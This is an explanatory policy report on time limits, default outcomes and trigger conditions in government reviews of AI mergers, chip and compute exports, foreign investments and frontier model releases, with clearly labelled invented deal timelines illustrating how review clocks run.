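# Time limits and trigger conditions for government review of AI mergers, compute deals and model releases

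## How a government review of an AI transaction works

Most commercial deals do not need a government's permission, but a minority must wait for it. In many countries, officials may examine a merger between two large companies, a foreign investment in a sensitive business or an export of restricted technology before it goes ahead, and then forbid it, allow it or allow it on conditions. Companies that build or supply artificial intelligence (AI) now face such reviews for mergers and investments; for large sales of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, or of computing capacity on those chips; and, in the United States since the summer of 2026, for the release of frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

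Two design choices, the trigger and the review clock, shape each of these reviews. The trigger is the condition that brings a transaction under review, or that moves it from a quick first look to a long one. The review clock is the period within which the authority must decide, counted from a defined starting event. What happens if that period ends without a decision also matters a great deal. Developers and understaffed officials plan around both the trigger and the clock.

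### From filing to outcome

A review usually begins when the companies notify the authority of their plan, which they may not complete until the review is over. Whether they have to notify depends mostly on size. The European Commission's *Mergers procedures*, a guide to merger review in the European Union, gives turnover thresholds. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes a test that combines the value of the deal with the size of the parties. Turnover is an awkward measure for AI because a start-up may have a valuable model or valuable engineers but hardly any sales. Some authorities therefore also hold a call-in power, which lets them review a transaction that the parties had no duty to notify. They can use it to review small deals that matter, but it leaves the parties to every small deal a little unsure whether theirs will be reviewed.

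Under the merger regulation that the European Union (2004) adopted, the review clock starts on the working day after the Commission receives the notification or, if something is missing, after it receives the complete information. Much of the work happens before then, in pre-notification, a stage of talks and draft filings that has no statutory time limit. A published day count can therefore tell a company little about its total wait. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, the Commission moves work into pre-notification to avoid running out of time, because the first period of the formal review is equally long for simple and complicated cases.

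The authority then carries out an initial review, which is the only review most deals face. The European Commission resolves more than 90 per cent of its merger cases at this stage, generally without asking for changes. According to Chambers, about 3 per cent go on to an in-depth review, the second and longer stage.

A case enters that small group in the EU when the Commission finds that the merger itself raises "serious doubts" about its compatibility with the common market, and in the United States when the agency needs more information and sends a "second request" for documents and data. The EU's second period runs from the day the Commission opens proceedings. The FTC explains that the American one normally starts only once both companies have "substantially complied" with the request, so a company with badly kept records lengthens its own review. European officials can suspend the count,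 which lawyers call stopping the clock, but only when one of the companies is to blame for their having to demand information by formal decision or order an inspection.

At the end of an in-depth review, the authority may clear the deal, clear it with conditions or oppose it. The Commission can prohibit a merger itself, while the American agencies have to ask a court to stop one. A safe harbour is a legal assurance that the authority will not reopen a cleared transaction except on stated grounds. The European Union regulation allows the Commission to revoke a clearance if it rests on incorrect information for which one of the companies is responsible, if it was obtained by deceit, or if a company breaches an obligation attached to the decision. Chambers identifies only one such revocation, Sanofi/Synthélabo in 1999, and that merger later went through with conditions after a fresh notification.

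A review can also lapse, meaning that the time limit expires without a reasoned decision. The outcome then depends on the law. EU merger law treats the deal as approved. Under *Article R151-6 of the French Monetary and Financial Code*, which covers foreign investment, an investor who hears nothing from the minister within the time limit at either stage has been refused. The Direction générale du Trésor, part of the French economy ministry, lists both silence and an express decision as ways the minister can refuse an investment. The rules may also leave the outcome undetermined.

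Officials may let the first waiting period expire because they have read the filing and found nothing to worry about. The FTC lists this among the agency's ordinary options, alongside ending the period early and asking for more information. Outsiders can't distinguish such a case from one in which nobody read the filing, so unexamined approvals are hard to count.

### Chip sales and model releases

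Mergers fit this sequence best, since lawmakers designed it for them. It applies to chip sales with small changes. The seller applies for an export licence, which in the United States comes from the Commerce Department, and the licence permits the sale but does not complete it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, and that none had shipped as of that month. Computing capacity is harder to fit into the sequence, because a developer in China can rent time on restricted chips in another country's data centre without any chip crossing the Chinese border. The department issued an interim rule on this practice on 16 November.

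In a model release, a company makes a product available to the public. No business changes hands and there is no closing date, so the release is not a transaction in the ordinary legal sense. No federal law requires the company to get the government's permission first. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models and states explicitly that it does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute authorizing it. Tam's *United States*, a survey of frontier AI safety requirements from late November 2026, records that bills to require evaluation before deployment had not become law.

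Officials nevertheless review releases much as they review deals, partly because both raise a similar worry. A completed merger is hard to undo, and a published model can be impossible to recall once people have copied it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order's treatment of advanced models with that of sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses and which governments have long monitored at the border.

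That June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Global access to Fable 5 returned after nineteen days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Two weeks into that period, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and the broad launch waited for what the news site Axios called a green light. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these events amount to a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with rather different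 politics, reaches the same conclusion. Both papers infer intentions from the sequence of events. OpenAI said that it acted on a request, and nobody has produced an order compelling it. Even so, developers know about these events when they decide whether to decline the next request.

### What a developer wants to know

Complaints that a review is "unpredictable" conflate three questions: whether an authority will review a transaction at all, how long the review will take, and what standard officials will use to judge it. The rules can be clear on one of these and leave another almost entirely uncertain.

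European merger control is clearest about whether a company has to notify a deal, which the company can usually work out from its accounts. The length of a review is less predictable than the official day counts suggest, because they leave out pre-notification, the discussions with the Commission before the formal filing. The Commission publishes its final decisions, so companies can at least read how officials applied the legal standard in earlier cases, and the merging companies can challenge a decision in court.

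American review of model releases is weak on all three, and weakest on the standard. The order applies to a "covered frontier model", which is one that the Director of the National Security Agency finds to be above a classified threshold of cyber capability. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies but cannot work out the answer alone. The order mentions access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, but it sets no consequence for when that period ends, so this is a case of the undetermined default. The details are supposed to be in a framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 but had not published by the next month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers among the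 things outsiders did not know.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. The same review can therefore be fairly predictable for one developer and opaque to its smaller competitor, which people overlook when they treat predictability as a property of the regime.

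The Atlantic Council article proposes that the government publish, at a minimum, which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. It accepts that some technical details of the testing may have to stay classified. That seems the right division between public and classified information, but a hard one to maintain, because with cyber capabilities the technical details may be most of what a developer needs to tell whether its model would trigger a review.

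### Two failures and one invented deal

If a review runs out of time, a risky transaction may proceed. A review that takes too long may end a harmless deal, because its financing and contract have end dates, or may delay a model until competitors have released a better one. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review period for model releases may be too short to identify the risks. Staffing affects both problems. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, renamed from CAISI to CAISSI in autumn 2026, had no permanent leader that November and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

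A fictional example shows how close together the two failures are. Brightwater, a cloud-computing company that also develops models, agrees on 11 January 2027 to buy Quillon, a forty-person start-up whose software checks unreleased AI models for security flaws. The authority has 30 calendar days for an initial review and 90 for an in-depth one. Either side may withdraw after the contract's final date of 31 July, and Quillon has enough cash to last until the end of August.

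The lawyers spend seven weeks on draft filings and notify on 1 March. The notification lacks a list of customers, which arrives on 8 March, so the clock starts on 9 March. On 7 April, day 30, officials open an in-depth review because two of Brightwater's competitors use Quillon's software and the deal would let Brightwater see their results. The new deadline is 6 July. On 10 May the officials demand internal emails and stop the clock from the following day. The emails arrive on 31 May, which moves the deadline by 21 days, to 27 July. In June half of the case team leaves to work on a larger merger. At the end of 27 July the officials have not finished their draft or made a decision.

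Suppose first that a deal is approved if the government doesn't respond in time. Brightwater completes the purchase on 28 July and gets both the software and information about its competitors' unreleased models. A simple condition keeping Quillon's test results from Brightwater's own developers would have solved this problem, but nobody had imposed one.

Now suppose that the purchase is blocked if the officials don't decide by the deadline. It would then fail three days before the contract's final date, and a new application would require at least another first look. Brightwater withdraws, and Quillon runs out of money in August. The two competitors may already have decided to change supplier, which would have left nothing to protect, but the officials did not get far enough in their review to find out.

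The deal, the dates and the amount of scrutiny are the same in both endings. The statutory clock ran for 120 of the 197 days between signature and lapse; 56 days passed before it started, and it was paused for 21. The example leaves out extensions, which officials often request when they see a deadline coming. How readily companies agree depends on what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. They have good reason to agree if the deal would then be blocked. If it would be approved, they might prefer to wait, unless they think officials under pressure would prohibit the deal rather than let it through unreviewed.

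Several kinds of evidence bear on how these choices work in practice. Statutes and regulations show what officials must do and what follows if they do nothing, but not how often that happens. Formal models predict how a deadline should change the behaviour of companies and officials. Natural experiments, in which a legislature changes a threshold for some deals but not others, let economists check whether behaviour did change, though usually in mergers unrelated to AI. Agency statistics cover many cases, but the agency chooses when to start counting. Case records keep the detail that averages lose, but they come disproportionately from deals controversial enough to leave a public trail. For frontier models, researchers first need to measure how long a competent test takes; without that, nobody can tell whether 30 days is ample or far too short. Where a government has already changed its deadline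 or default outcome, comparing the years before and after comes closest to a trial of the whole design, as long as not too much else changed.

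## Time limits in existing laws and what happens when they expire

Lawmakers have set time limits for government review of mergers, foreign investments, exports and telecoms licences, and any of these may apply to an AI company. The limits are hard to compare because some laws count calendar days and others count working days. British investment law and American foreign-investment law each allow 105 days across three fixed stages, but the British law counts working days and the American law counts calendar days, so the British total is at least 21 weeks and the American total is 15.

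The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal departments, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. Executive Order 13913 established a different group in 2020 to advise the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) when a company with foreign owners applies for an American telecoms licence. Executive Order 12981, from 1995, sets how long the Commerce Department and its partner agencies may spend on an export licence application. Days in the table are calendar days unless marked as working days.

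| Law | Length | Start | Extension | What stops the clock | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mergers: Hart-Scott-Rodino Act | 30 days; after a second request, until 30 days after the companies comply | Both companies' complete filings arrive | The second request itself | No separate rule; the last 30 days wait for compliance | Companies may close, but agencies may still sue |
| EU Merger Regulation | 25 working days, then 90 | Working day after a complete notification | First stage to 35; second to 105, plus up to 20 more at the companies' request or with their consent | A company's fault forces a formal demand for information or an inspection | The law treats the merger as approved |
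| CFIUS, full notice | 45 days, then 45, then 15 for the President | The committee accepts the notice | One extra 15 days of investigation in extraordinary circumstances | A lapse in government funding | Undetermined |
| UK National Security and Investment Act | 30 working days; after a call-in, 30 and then 45 | Acceptance of the notification; then the call-in notice | Further periods that the buyer agrees to in writing | A formal notice demanding information or attendance | No approval; a deal in a mandatory sector is void if completed |
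| US export licences: Executive Order 12981 | 90 days to decide or refer to the President | Commerce registers a complete application | Delay that the applicant agrees to | Certain checks and consultations, including with foreign governments | Export stays barred |
| US telecoms: Executive Order 13913 | 120 days, then 90 | The committee's chair finds the applicant's answers complete | The committee may add time if the applicant ignores further questions | No separate rule | Undetermined; the FCC must still decide |
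| China: Anti-Monopoly Law | 30 days, then 90 | The authority receives complete documents | Up to 60 days | Missing documents, major new facts, or a request from the companies while they discuss conditions | Companies may proceed |

### Laws under which the deal may proceed

The U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period* bars companies from completing a notifiable acquisition until both have filed and the waiting period has expired. They may then close the deal even if the agencies have not reviewed the filings. The agencies must go to court to stop a merger, so the end of the waiting period is in effect their last chance to do so before the deal closes.

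The expiry of the time limit does not protect the companies from a later challenge. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act preserves the agencies' right to challenge a merger at any time, even one they chose not to oppose. The FTC investigated Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012, let it go ahead, and sued over it in December 2020. The company, by then called Meta, won in November 2025 because the judge found that it held no monopoly. The outcome of the 2012 investigation did not shield it from the suit. A late challenge is still much harder, because the two businesses have usually merged their staff and systems by then.

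Under Article 10(6) of the regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in 2004, a merger counts as compatible with the common market, and is therefore cleared, if the Commission does not decide in time. The companies are then in the same position as if officials had examined and approved the deal. Their position may even be slightly better, because the Commission's power to revoke a clearance refers to a decision it has taken, and in this case it has taken none. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that reading.

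China's Anti-Monopoly Law also lets companies carry out a merger if the authority has not decided by the end of either stage. With the full extension, the two stages total 180 days. This is the longest fixed total set in calendar days among the merger laws in the table, although the EU's limits, which are set in working days, are longer when converted to calendar days.

### Laws under which the deal stays barred

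In 17 sensitive sectors of the British economy, a buyer may need government approval before completing an acquisition. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions* (2023) warns that a notifiable acquisition completed without approval is void and may bring civil or criminal penalties. The Act has no clause that approves a deal automatically if the government misses its deadline. A buyer who hears nothing can complain or ask a court to order a decision, but cannot safely complete the deal.

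Outside those sectors, notification is voluntary, and a deal completed without approval is not void. The official notes to the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021) describe the assessment period as the time in which the minister must either impose remedies through a final order or give notice that no further action will follow. If the minister did neither, the power to impose remedies would probably end, so a missed deadline may well help the buyer. Missing the deadline can therefore have nearly opposite effects under the Act, depending on the target's sector.

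The Commerce Department must act on an export license application within nine days of registering it or refer it to other departments, normally State, Defense and Energy. Each of these has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and Executive Order 12981 treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes through a series of committees and can reach the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting periods that the order excludes.

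A department that answers late therefore loses its say in the decision, which gives it a reason to answer on time. If the whole process runs past 90 days, a chip exporter has grounds to complain but still can't ship, because the chips need a licence and none is issued automatically. Under French investment law, the minister's silence counts as a refusal, so the applicant at least knows the outcome. An American exporter with an overdue application has neither a licence nor a refusal to appeal against.

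### CFIUS and the value of a safe harbour

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, CFIUS must complete its review within 45 days of accepting a notice, and any investigation within another 45. The review period was 30 days until Congress amended the law in 2018. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Completion or termination of investigation and report to the President* permits one 15-day extension, only for a force majeure event or to protect national security. If the committee's members cannot agree on a recommendation, the chair must send the President a report setting out their differing views. The President then has 15 days to announce a decision.

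None of these provisions covers what happens if the committee or the President misses a deadline, so the answer has to come from the safe harbour rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Finality of actions under section 721* lists the events that end the government's power to act against a deal. The committee can tell the parties in writing that the deal is outside its jurisdiction or that it has concluded all action, or the President can announce a decision not to intervene. A missed deadline is not on the list, so companies that close a deal after one break no rule by doing so, but the President could still order them to sell the business they bought.

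Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program* explains that the committee's jurisdiction to call in a transaction never expires, and Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* gives the example of a July 2025 order that unwound an acquisition from 2020. A deal with safe harbour is better protected. The committee may reopen it if a party gave false or misleading information or left out something material. It may also reopen it after a material breach of a condition, but only if no other adequate remedy exists.

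Officials can also meet the deadline without giving the parties a safe harbour. A party may file a short declaration, generally of up to five pages, in place of a full notice, and the committee must respond within 30 days. It may respond that it cannot complete its work on the basis of the declaration and that the parties may file a notice if they want clearance. The lawyers Mitchell and Dumbacher call this response the "shoulder shrug" in *CFIUS Un-Tolled* (2026). It meets the deadline, but for the buyer it differs from a lapse mainly in providing a letter to show the bank.

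In 2026 the committee reportedly added an internal "shot clock", a procedure for sending slow cases to more senior officials. This may well speed cases up, but Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026) cautions that the procedure does not appear in any public rule and gives the parties no enforceable deadline.

The telecoms committee has even less formal power over the outcome, because it only advises. If it overruns its 120- or 90-day limit, the applicant still has no licence, and the FCC must decide whether to keep waiting for its national security advice or act without it. Executive Order 13913 does not treat a late recommendation as favourable.

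### Four ways to stretch a time limit

Companies and officials can lengthen most of these reviews without breaking a deadline, starting with pre-notification. Unusually, CFIUS must comment on a draft notice or accept a formal one within ten business days, provided that the parties concede that it has jurisdiction. Reed Smith's *CFIUS annual report for 2025* gives an average of 5.35 business days for drafts. But a comment satisfies the rule, the parties then have to revise and resubmit the filing, and the law does not limit the number of rounds. Mitchell and Dumbacher thought that the committee might give lower-risk filings more rounds of comments in the spring of 2026 to avoid starting too many reviews at once, but they considered it more likely that officials would start cases quickly and deal with the backlog towards the end of the reviews.

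An "incomplete" filing has much the same effect, except that the company has formally submitted it and may believe the review period has begun. CFIUS, like the European Commission, does not start the review period until the filing is complete. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Beginning of 45-day review period* requires an official to find that the notice meets the content rules, confirm payment of the fee and circulate the notice to every member before accepting it. Completeness is partly a matter of judgement, and the officials who judge it must also meet the deadline. An official who expects a hard case, even one acting in good faith, will naturally want a fuller file before starting.

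National competition agencies in the EU have 15 working days to ask the Commission to take over the review of a merger. In July 2025 the EU's General Court held that this period starts only when someone actively sends the agency relevant and sufficient information about the deal, according to Baker Botts' *Referrals under Article 22 EUMR*. A company that relies on a press release or a courtesy email may therefore find months later that the referral period never started.

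Officials can also stop the clock after a review has started, though the laws differ greatly in how easily. The Commission may do so only if a company is at fault. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a British minister can stop the clock by formally requesting information, and it restarts only when the minister confirms that the company has complied or that the time for complying has passed. The minister must confirm this "as soon as practicable", so the time officials spend checking the answer does not count either. China's law also allows a pause for major new facts, even if no one is at fault. CFIUS has no general power to stop the clock while it waits for answers, but if the parties do not reply within three business days, it may reject their notice and make them start again.

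Withdrawing a filing and resubmitting it restarts the time limit. In American merger reviews, according to the National Law Review (2025), a company may do this only once, and it pays no second fee if it resubmits within two business days. The Federal Trade Commission's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* limits the free refiling to the initial waiting period, before a second request. Refiling gives the agency 30 more days for its initial review, and the company hopes to avoid a second request, which would take much longer.

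CFIUS sets no such limit for full notices. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of notices*, the parties may ask to withdraw at any time before the case ends, the committee will "ordinarily" agree, and a resubmitted notice counts as new. Officials may impose interim protections and set a date for the resubmission. Of the 207 notices filed in 2025, the parties withdrew 61 and refiled 51, according to the National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. The parties formally make the request, but lawyers also describe the committee asking them to, and a company in the last week of an investigation is in a weak position to refuse.

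Congress evidently saw the problem when it created the mandatory declaration in 2018. It barred the committee from asking parties to withdraw and refile a declaration, except to correct material errors or omissions, but set no similar rule for full notices. That was a reasonable compromise, since a declaration is meant to be quick and a full notice may involve conditions that take months to negotiate, but it leaves the statutory limit weakest in the hardest cases.

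### What a government shutdown does to the CFIUS clock

The committee's deadlines also stop when Congress fails to fund the government. An article on Mondaq, written when the first stage still lasted 30 days, discussed the then-open question of what would happen if the committee sent a case to the President just before a shutdown and the government stayed closed for the next 15 days. The 2018 amendments answered part of this question by suspending every deadline in the subsection on reviews and investigations during a lapse in appropriations.

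The President's 15-day limit is in another subsection. The committee's own rule likewise covers only time limits "imposed on the Committee", as quoted in HSF Kramer's *Current funding lapse injects timing uncertainty to acquisitions/investments subject to CFIUS jurisdiction* (2025). On a plain reading, a shutdown pauses the committee's deadlines but not the President's. The omission may be deliberate, since a President can presumably sign an order during a shutdown.

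Under this rule, three funding lapses within eight months suspended CFIUS deadlines for more than 120 days in total, which is longer than the entire statutory process. The first lapse ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and a short one began on 31 January 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). The third began on 14 February and lasted 76 days. Only the Department of Homeland Security lost its funding in the third lapse, but the department is a member of CFIUS, which suspended the deadlines for every case.

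The effect on a company depended on where its filing stood. If the committee had already accepted a notice, officials kept analysing it, though more slowly, and cleared some cases. When the pause ended, the review resumed with the same number of days left. Freshfields' *CFIUS Review Resumes Following DHS Funding* (2026) gives the example of a review with 15 days remaining on 14 February, which would now end on 15 May. If the committee had not accepted the filing, it stayed in the queue, and the ten-business-day limit for comments or acceptance also stopped, so the company had no date to plan around.

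When funding returned, the ten-day periods for all the waiting notices began together. Mitchell and Dumbacher warned that if officials started the reviews quickly, the first-stage deadlines would bunch in the first three weeks of June. They and Freshfields both expected this to send more cases into a second-stage investigation. These were only forecasts, made by practising lawyers in the first days of May, but the mechanism is plausible. Although investigations are meant for cases with a security concern, a case without one can also be investigated if a backlog keeps officials from finishing the first stage in time.

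CFIUS deadlines are suspended during a government shutdown, so the committee keeps its full review time, but the companies have to wait for Congress to restore funding. American merger law has no equivalent suspension. Its 30-day waiting period keeps running, and the deal may close when the period ends, even if a staff shortage has made the review less thorough.

### One filing on the CFIUS calendar

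Under these rules, five weeks can pass between the draft notice and day 1 of the review, as in this invented example. Halvorsen, a Norwegian software company, agrees to buy Redbud, an American start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Halvorsen's lawyers concede that the committee has jurisdiction and submit a draft notice on Monday 1 March 2027. The committee sends comments on 15 March, the last day allowed. The lawyers file the formal notice a week later, and the committee accepts it on 5 April, again the last day allowed.

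The review ends on 19 May, its forty-fifth day, with one unresolved concern, which is that Redbud holds confidential designs for an American defence supplier. An investigation opens on 20 May, and its forty-fifth day is Saturday 3 July. The deadline moves to the next business day, and Monday is the Independence Day holiday, so the committee has until Tuesday 6 July. If the parties have agreed by then how to keep the designs in the United States, the committee concludes the case in writing, and Halvorsen has its safe harbour 127 days after the draft notice.

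Suppose the agreement is nearly ready by the end of June but one department still objects to a clause. The committee could send the case to the President, who would have until 21 July to decide. Halvorsen would not welcome that, because both presidential decisions on transactions notified in 2025 were prohibitions. The officials would also rather finish the agreement. So the company withdraws its notice on 2 July with the committee's consent, and the committee accepts a new one on 6 July, the day the original review period would have ended.

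The second review ends on 19 August, and another investigation opens the next day. Because its forty-fifth day, 3 October, is a Sunday, the committee has until 4 October. The limit is now 217 days after the draft notice, including 90 days added by refiling to settle one clause, although nobody has missed a deadline. If the purchase contract had a final date of 31 August, the parties would have had to renegotiate it in the middle of the second investigation, and Redbud's owners could have asked for a better price.

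The American fiscal year ends on 30 September. If Congress had not passed a budget by then and the lapse in funding lasted 43 days, as it did in 2025, the last three days of the investigation would run from 13 to 15 November, ending 259 days after the draft. The committee could still ask Halvorsen to withdraw and refile again.

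## Conditions that trigger an in-depth review

In the invented Halvorsen deal, CFIUS opened an investigation because Redbud held confidential designs for a defence supplier. An official had to read the file and decide that the designs were a problem, since neither the price of the deal nor Redbud's line of business would have shown that Redbud held them.

A legislature can tie a review to the size of a deal, the target's sector, a technical quantity such as the computing power used to train a model, or an official finding of possible harm (a threat-based trigger). The first three mostly determine whether a deal is reviewed at all. Moving a deal to an in-depth review nearly always requires a judgement, such as the European Commission's "serious doubts".

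### Size

In the United States, a buyer in 2026 generally has to notify the government of a share purchase only if its total holding in the company will be worth more than $133.9 million. For holdings between that figure and roughly $535 million, the requirement also depends on the size of the two companies. The FTC adjusts both figures every year. A purely passive investor is exempt if it holds no more than 10 per cent of the votes.

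EU merger law sets turnover thresholds and also requires that the buyer gain control, which is harder to measure. Whether a minority stake gives control depends on the buyer's votes and vetoes.

CFIUS and the British investment regime have no minimum deal value because their officials worry about what a foreign investor could learn or influence, and a small stake can sometimes provide as much access as a large one. The American outbound programme, which restricts American investment in Chinese technology companies, is based on the same reasoning. In July 2026 the Treasury fined a company $200,000 because a subsidiary had not reported a $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics business, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

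The Treasury has since proposed an exemption for investments of up to $50,000. According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), the exemption covers only deals that investors must report, although KSAT describes it as a general floor. The same proposal would prohibit AI investments outright, so the exemption would not help AI investors.

### Sector lists

AI is one of the 17 sectors in which a buyer needs the British government's approval, normally when its stake in a company rises above 25 per cent. The 2021 regulations define AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret the data in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards a specific objective. This definition describes a great deal of ordinary software, so the AI category covers only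 companies that research AI, or develop or produce things that use it, for identification or tracking, advanced robotics or cyber security.

That list of purposes suits specialised products better than general-purpose models. A company may train a model to write software and then discover that the model is also good at finding security flaws. Its lawyers must then decide whether it has developed AI "for the purposes of" cyber security, and a wrong answer could void the sale of the company.

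The government consulted on a new definition in 2025. Its draft left out companies that only use off-the-shelf AI internally, but added companies whose work creates or improves AI capabilities. Some of the 25 respondents on this sector thought the draft would still catch routine business, and some asked for a threshold in computing power. In the UK Government's response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (March 2026), ministers agreed to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and to exclude routine uses of licensed ones. They also promised to reconsider which kinds of testing raise security concerns, a change that would matter to a business like the fictional Quillon. They did not announce a computing threshold.

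The new definition needs secondary legislation, which ministers planned to introduce later in 2026. Although officials had several years of filings to consult, the government's original estimate, cited by Taylor Wessing (2026), was that the changes across all sectors could lead to between 10 fewer and 35 more notifications a year.

The European Union has also extended its use of sector lists. From 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026), its revised foreign-investment regulation will require every member state to screen investments in certain sectors. Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation* lists companies that research or develop AI systems "meeting specified criteria" among the targets that must be screened. A company that only uses AI would not qualify on that ground. National governments still decide each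 case, and according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026), they must also screen foreign investments made through subsidiaries in the EU.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. For most language models, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 10²⁵ operations. The developer can estimate this figure before training starts, which makes it attractive as a trigger.

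| Rule | Threshold in operations | What follows | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission within two weeks | In force |
| US outbound investment | More than 10²⁵ | Investment prohibited | In force; Treasury proposes to replace it |
| US outbound investment, mainly biological sequence data | More than 10²⁴ | Investment prohibited | In force; Treasury proposes to replace it |
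| US outbound investment | More than 10²³ | Investor must notify the Treasury | In force; Treasury proposes to replace it |
| US export rule on model weights, January 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Exporter needs a licence | Abandoned in May 2025 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main training run. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can arise before the model exists. In the notice, the developer may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark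 performance and number of users.

A notice under the AI Act does not stop the developer from releasing the model. Classification as a model with systemic risk requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission has no deadline for answering the developer's arguments against classification, and there is no default outcome if it doesn't answer, because the release does not depend on its answer.

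The American outbound investment thresholds are more drastic because they can ban a deal outright. According to Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, the current rules bar Americans from making a covered investment in a Chinese developer whose AI system took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data were primarily biological sequences. The ban also covers systems designed exclusively or intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, regardless of compute. If training took between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, the investor may normally go ahead but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

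The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* notes that the US outbound investment programme, unlike CFIUS, has no case-by-case review. Meeting the threshold can be enough to prohibit an investment, with no later review in which an official could find the deal harmless. The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), so a shortage of reviewers is unlikely to explain the lack of case-by-case review.

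In December 2025, Congress put the programme into statute in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to implement the law by dropping the compute thresholds and prohibiting covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, termed a "super intelligence system" in the proposal. The ban would extend to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. According to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026), the act allows the Treasury to set technical thresholds and does not require it to abandon them. The existing rules apply until new ones take effect. The public may comment until 7 December 2026, and the law calls for final regulations by 13 March 2027.

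The Treasury explains, in a passage Holland & Knight quote, that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, illustrates the difficulty. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations under the formula. That is a third of the general threshold for a ban, although the model was competitive with the best American models of the time.

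This is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but it doesn't by itself justify a ban on everything. Under the proposal, a Chinese company that builds a customer-service product on someone else's model would count as a developer. The Treasury would in effect replace a technical threshold with a very broad sector definition. Investors could predict the result more easily, but the ban would also cover many investments that pose little danger.

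### Threat-based findings

Before CFIUS imposes conditions on a deal or refers it to the President, its regulations require a risk analysis supported by credible evidence. The analysis has three parts:

- The threat is the foreign investor's intention and capability to harm national security.
- The vulnerability is whatever makes the American business susceptible to such harm, such as secret designs or sensitive personal data.
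- The consequence is the damage that could reasonably result if the investor exploited the vulnerability.

The parts work a little like factors in a multiplication, although the regulations assign no numbers. A hostile government gains few ways to do harm by buying a chain of car washes, while a friendly pension fund that invests in a missile maker could do great damage but probably has no wish to. An AI developer can assess its own vulnerabilities fairly well but knows much less about the threat, because the intelligence agencies' assessment of the investor is classified.

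The committee must open an investigation, its in-depth review, if it finds that the transaction threatens to impair national security and nobody has yet dealt with the threat. Under the regulations, it is enough for one voting member to believe this. The committee must also investigate if the department leading the case recommends it and the committee agrees. An investigation is also required if a foreign government would control the American business, or if a foreign buyer would control critical infrastructure in a way that could impair national security. In either of these two cases, the Treasury and the lead department can avoid an investigation by jointly determining that the deal will not impair national security.

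To block a deal, the President needs credible evidence that the foreign investor "might" take action that threatens national security, and must find that other laws do not offer adequate protection. The statute does not define national security, and courts cannot review the President's findings.

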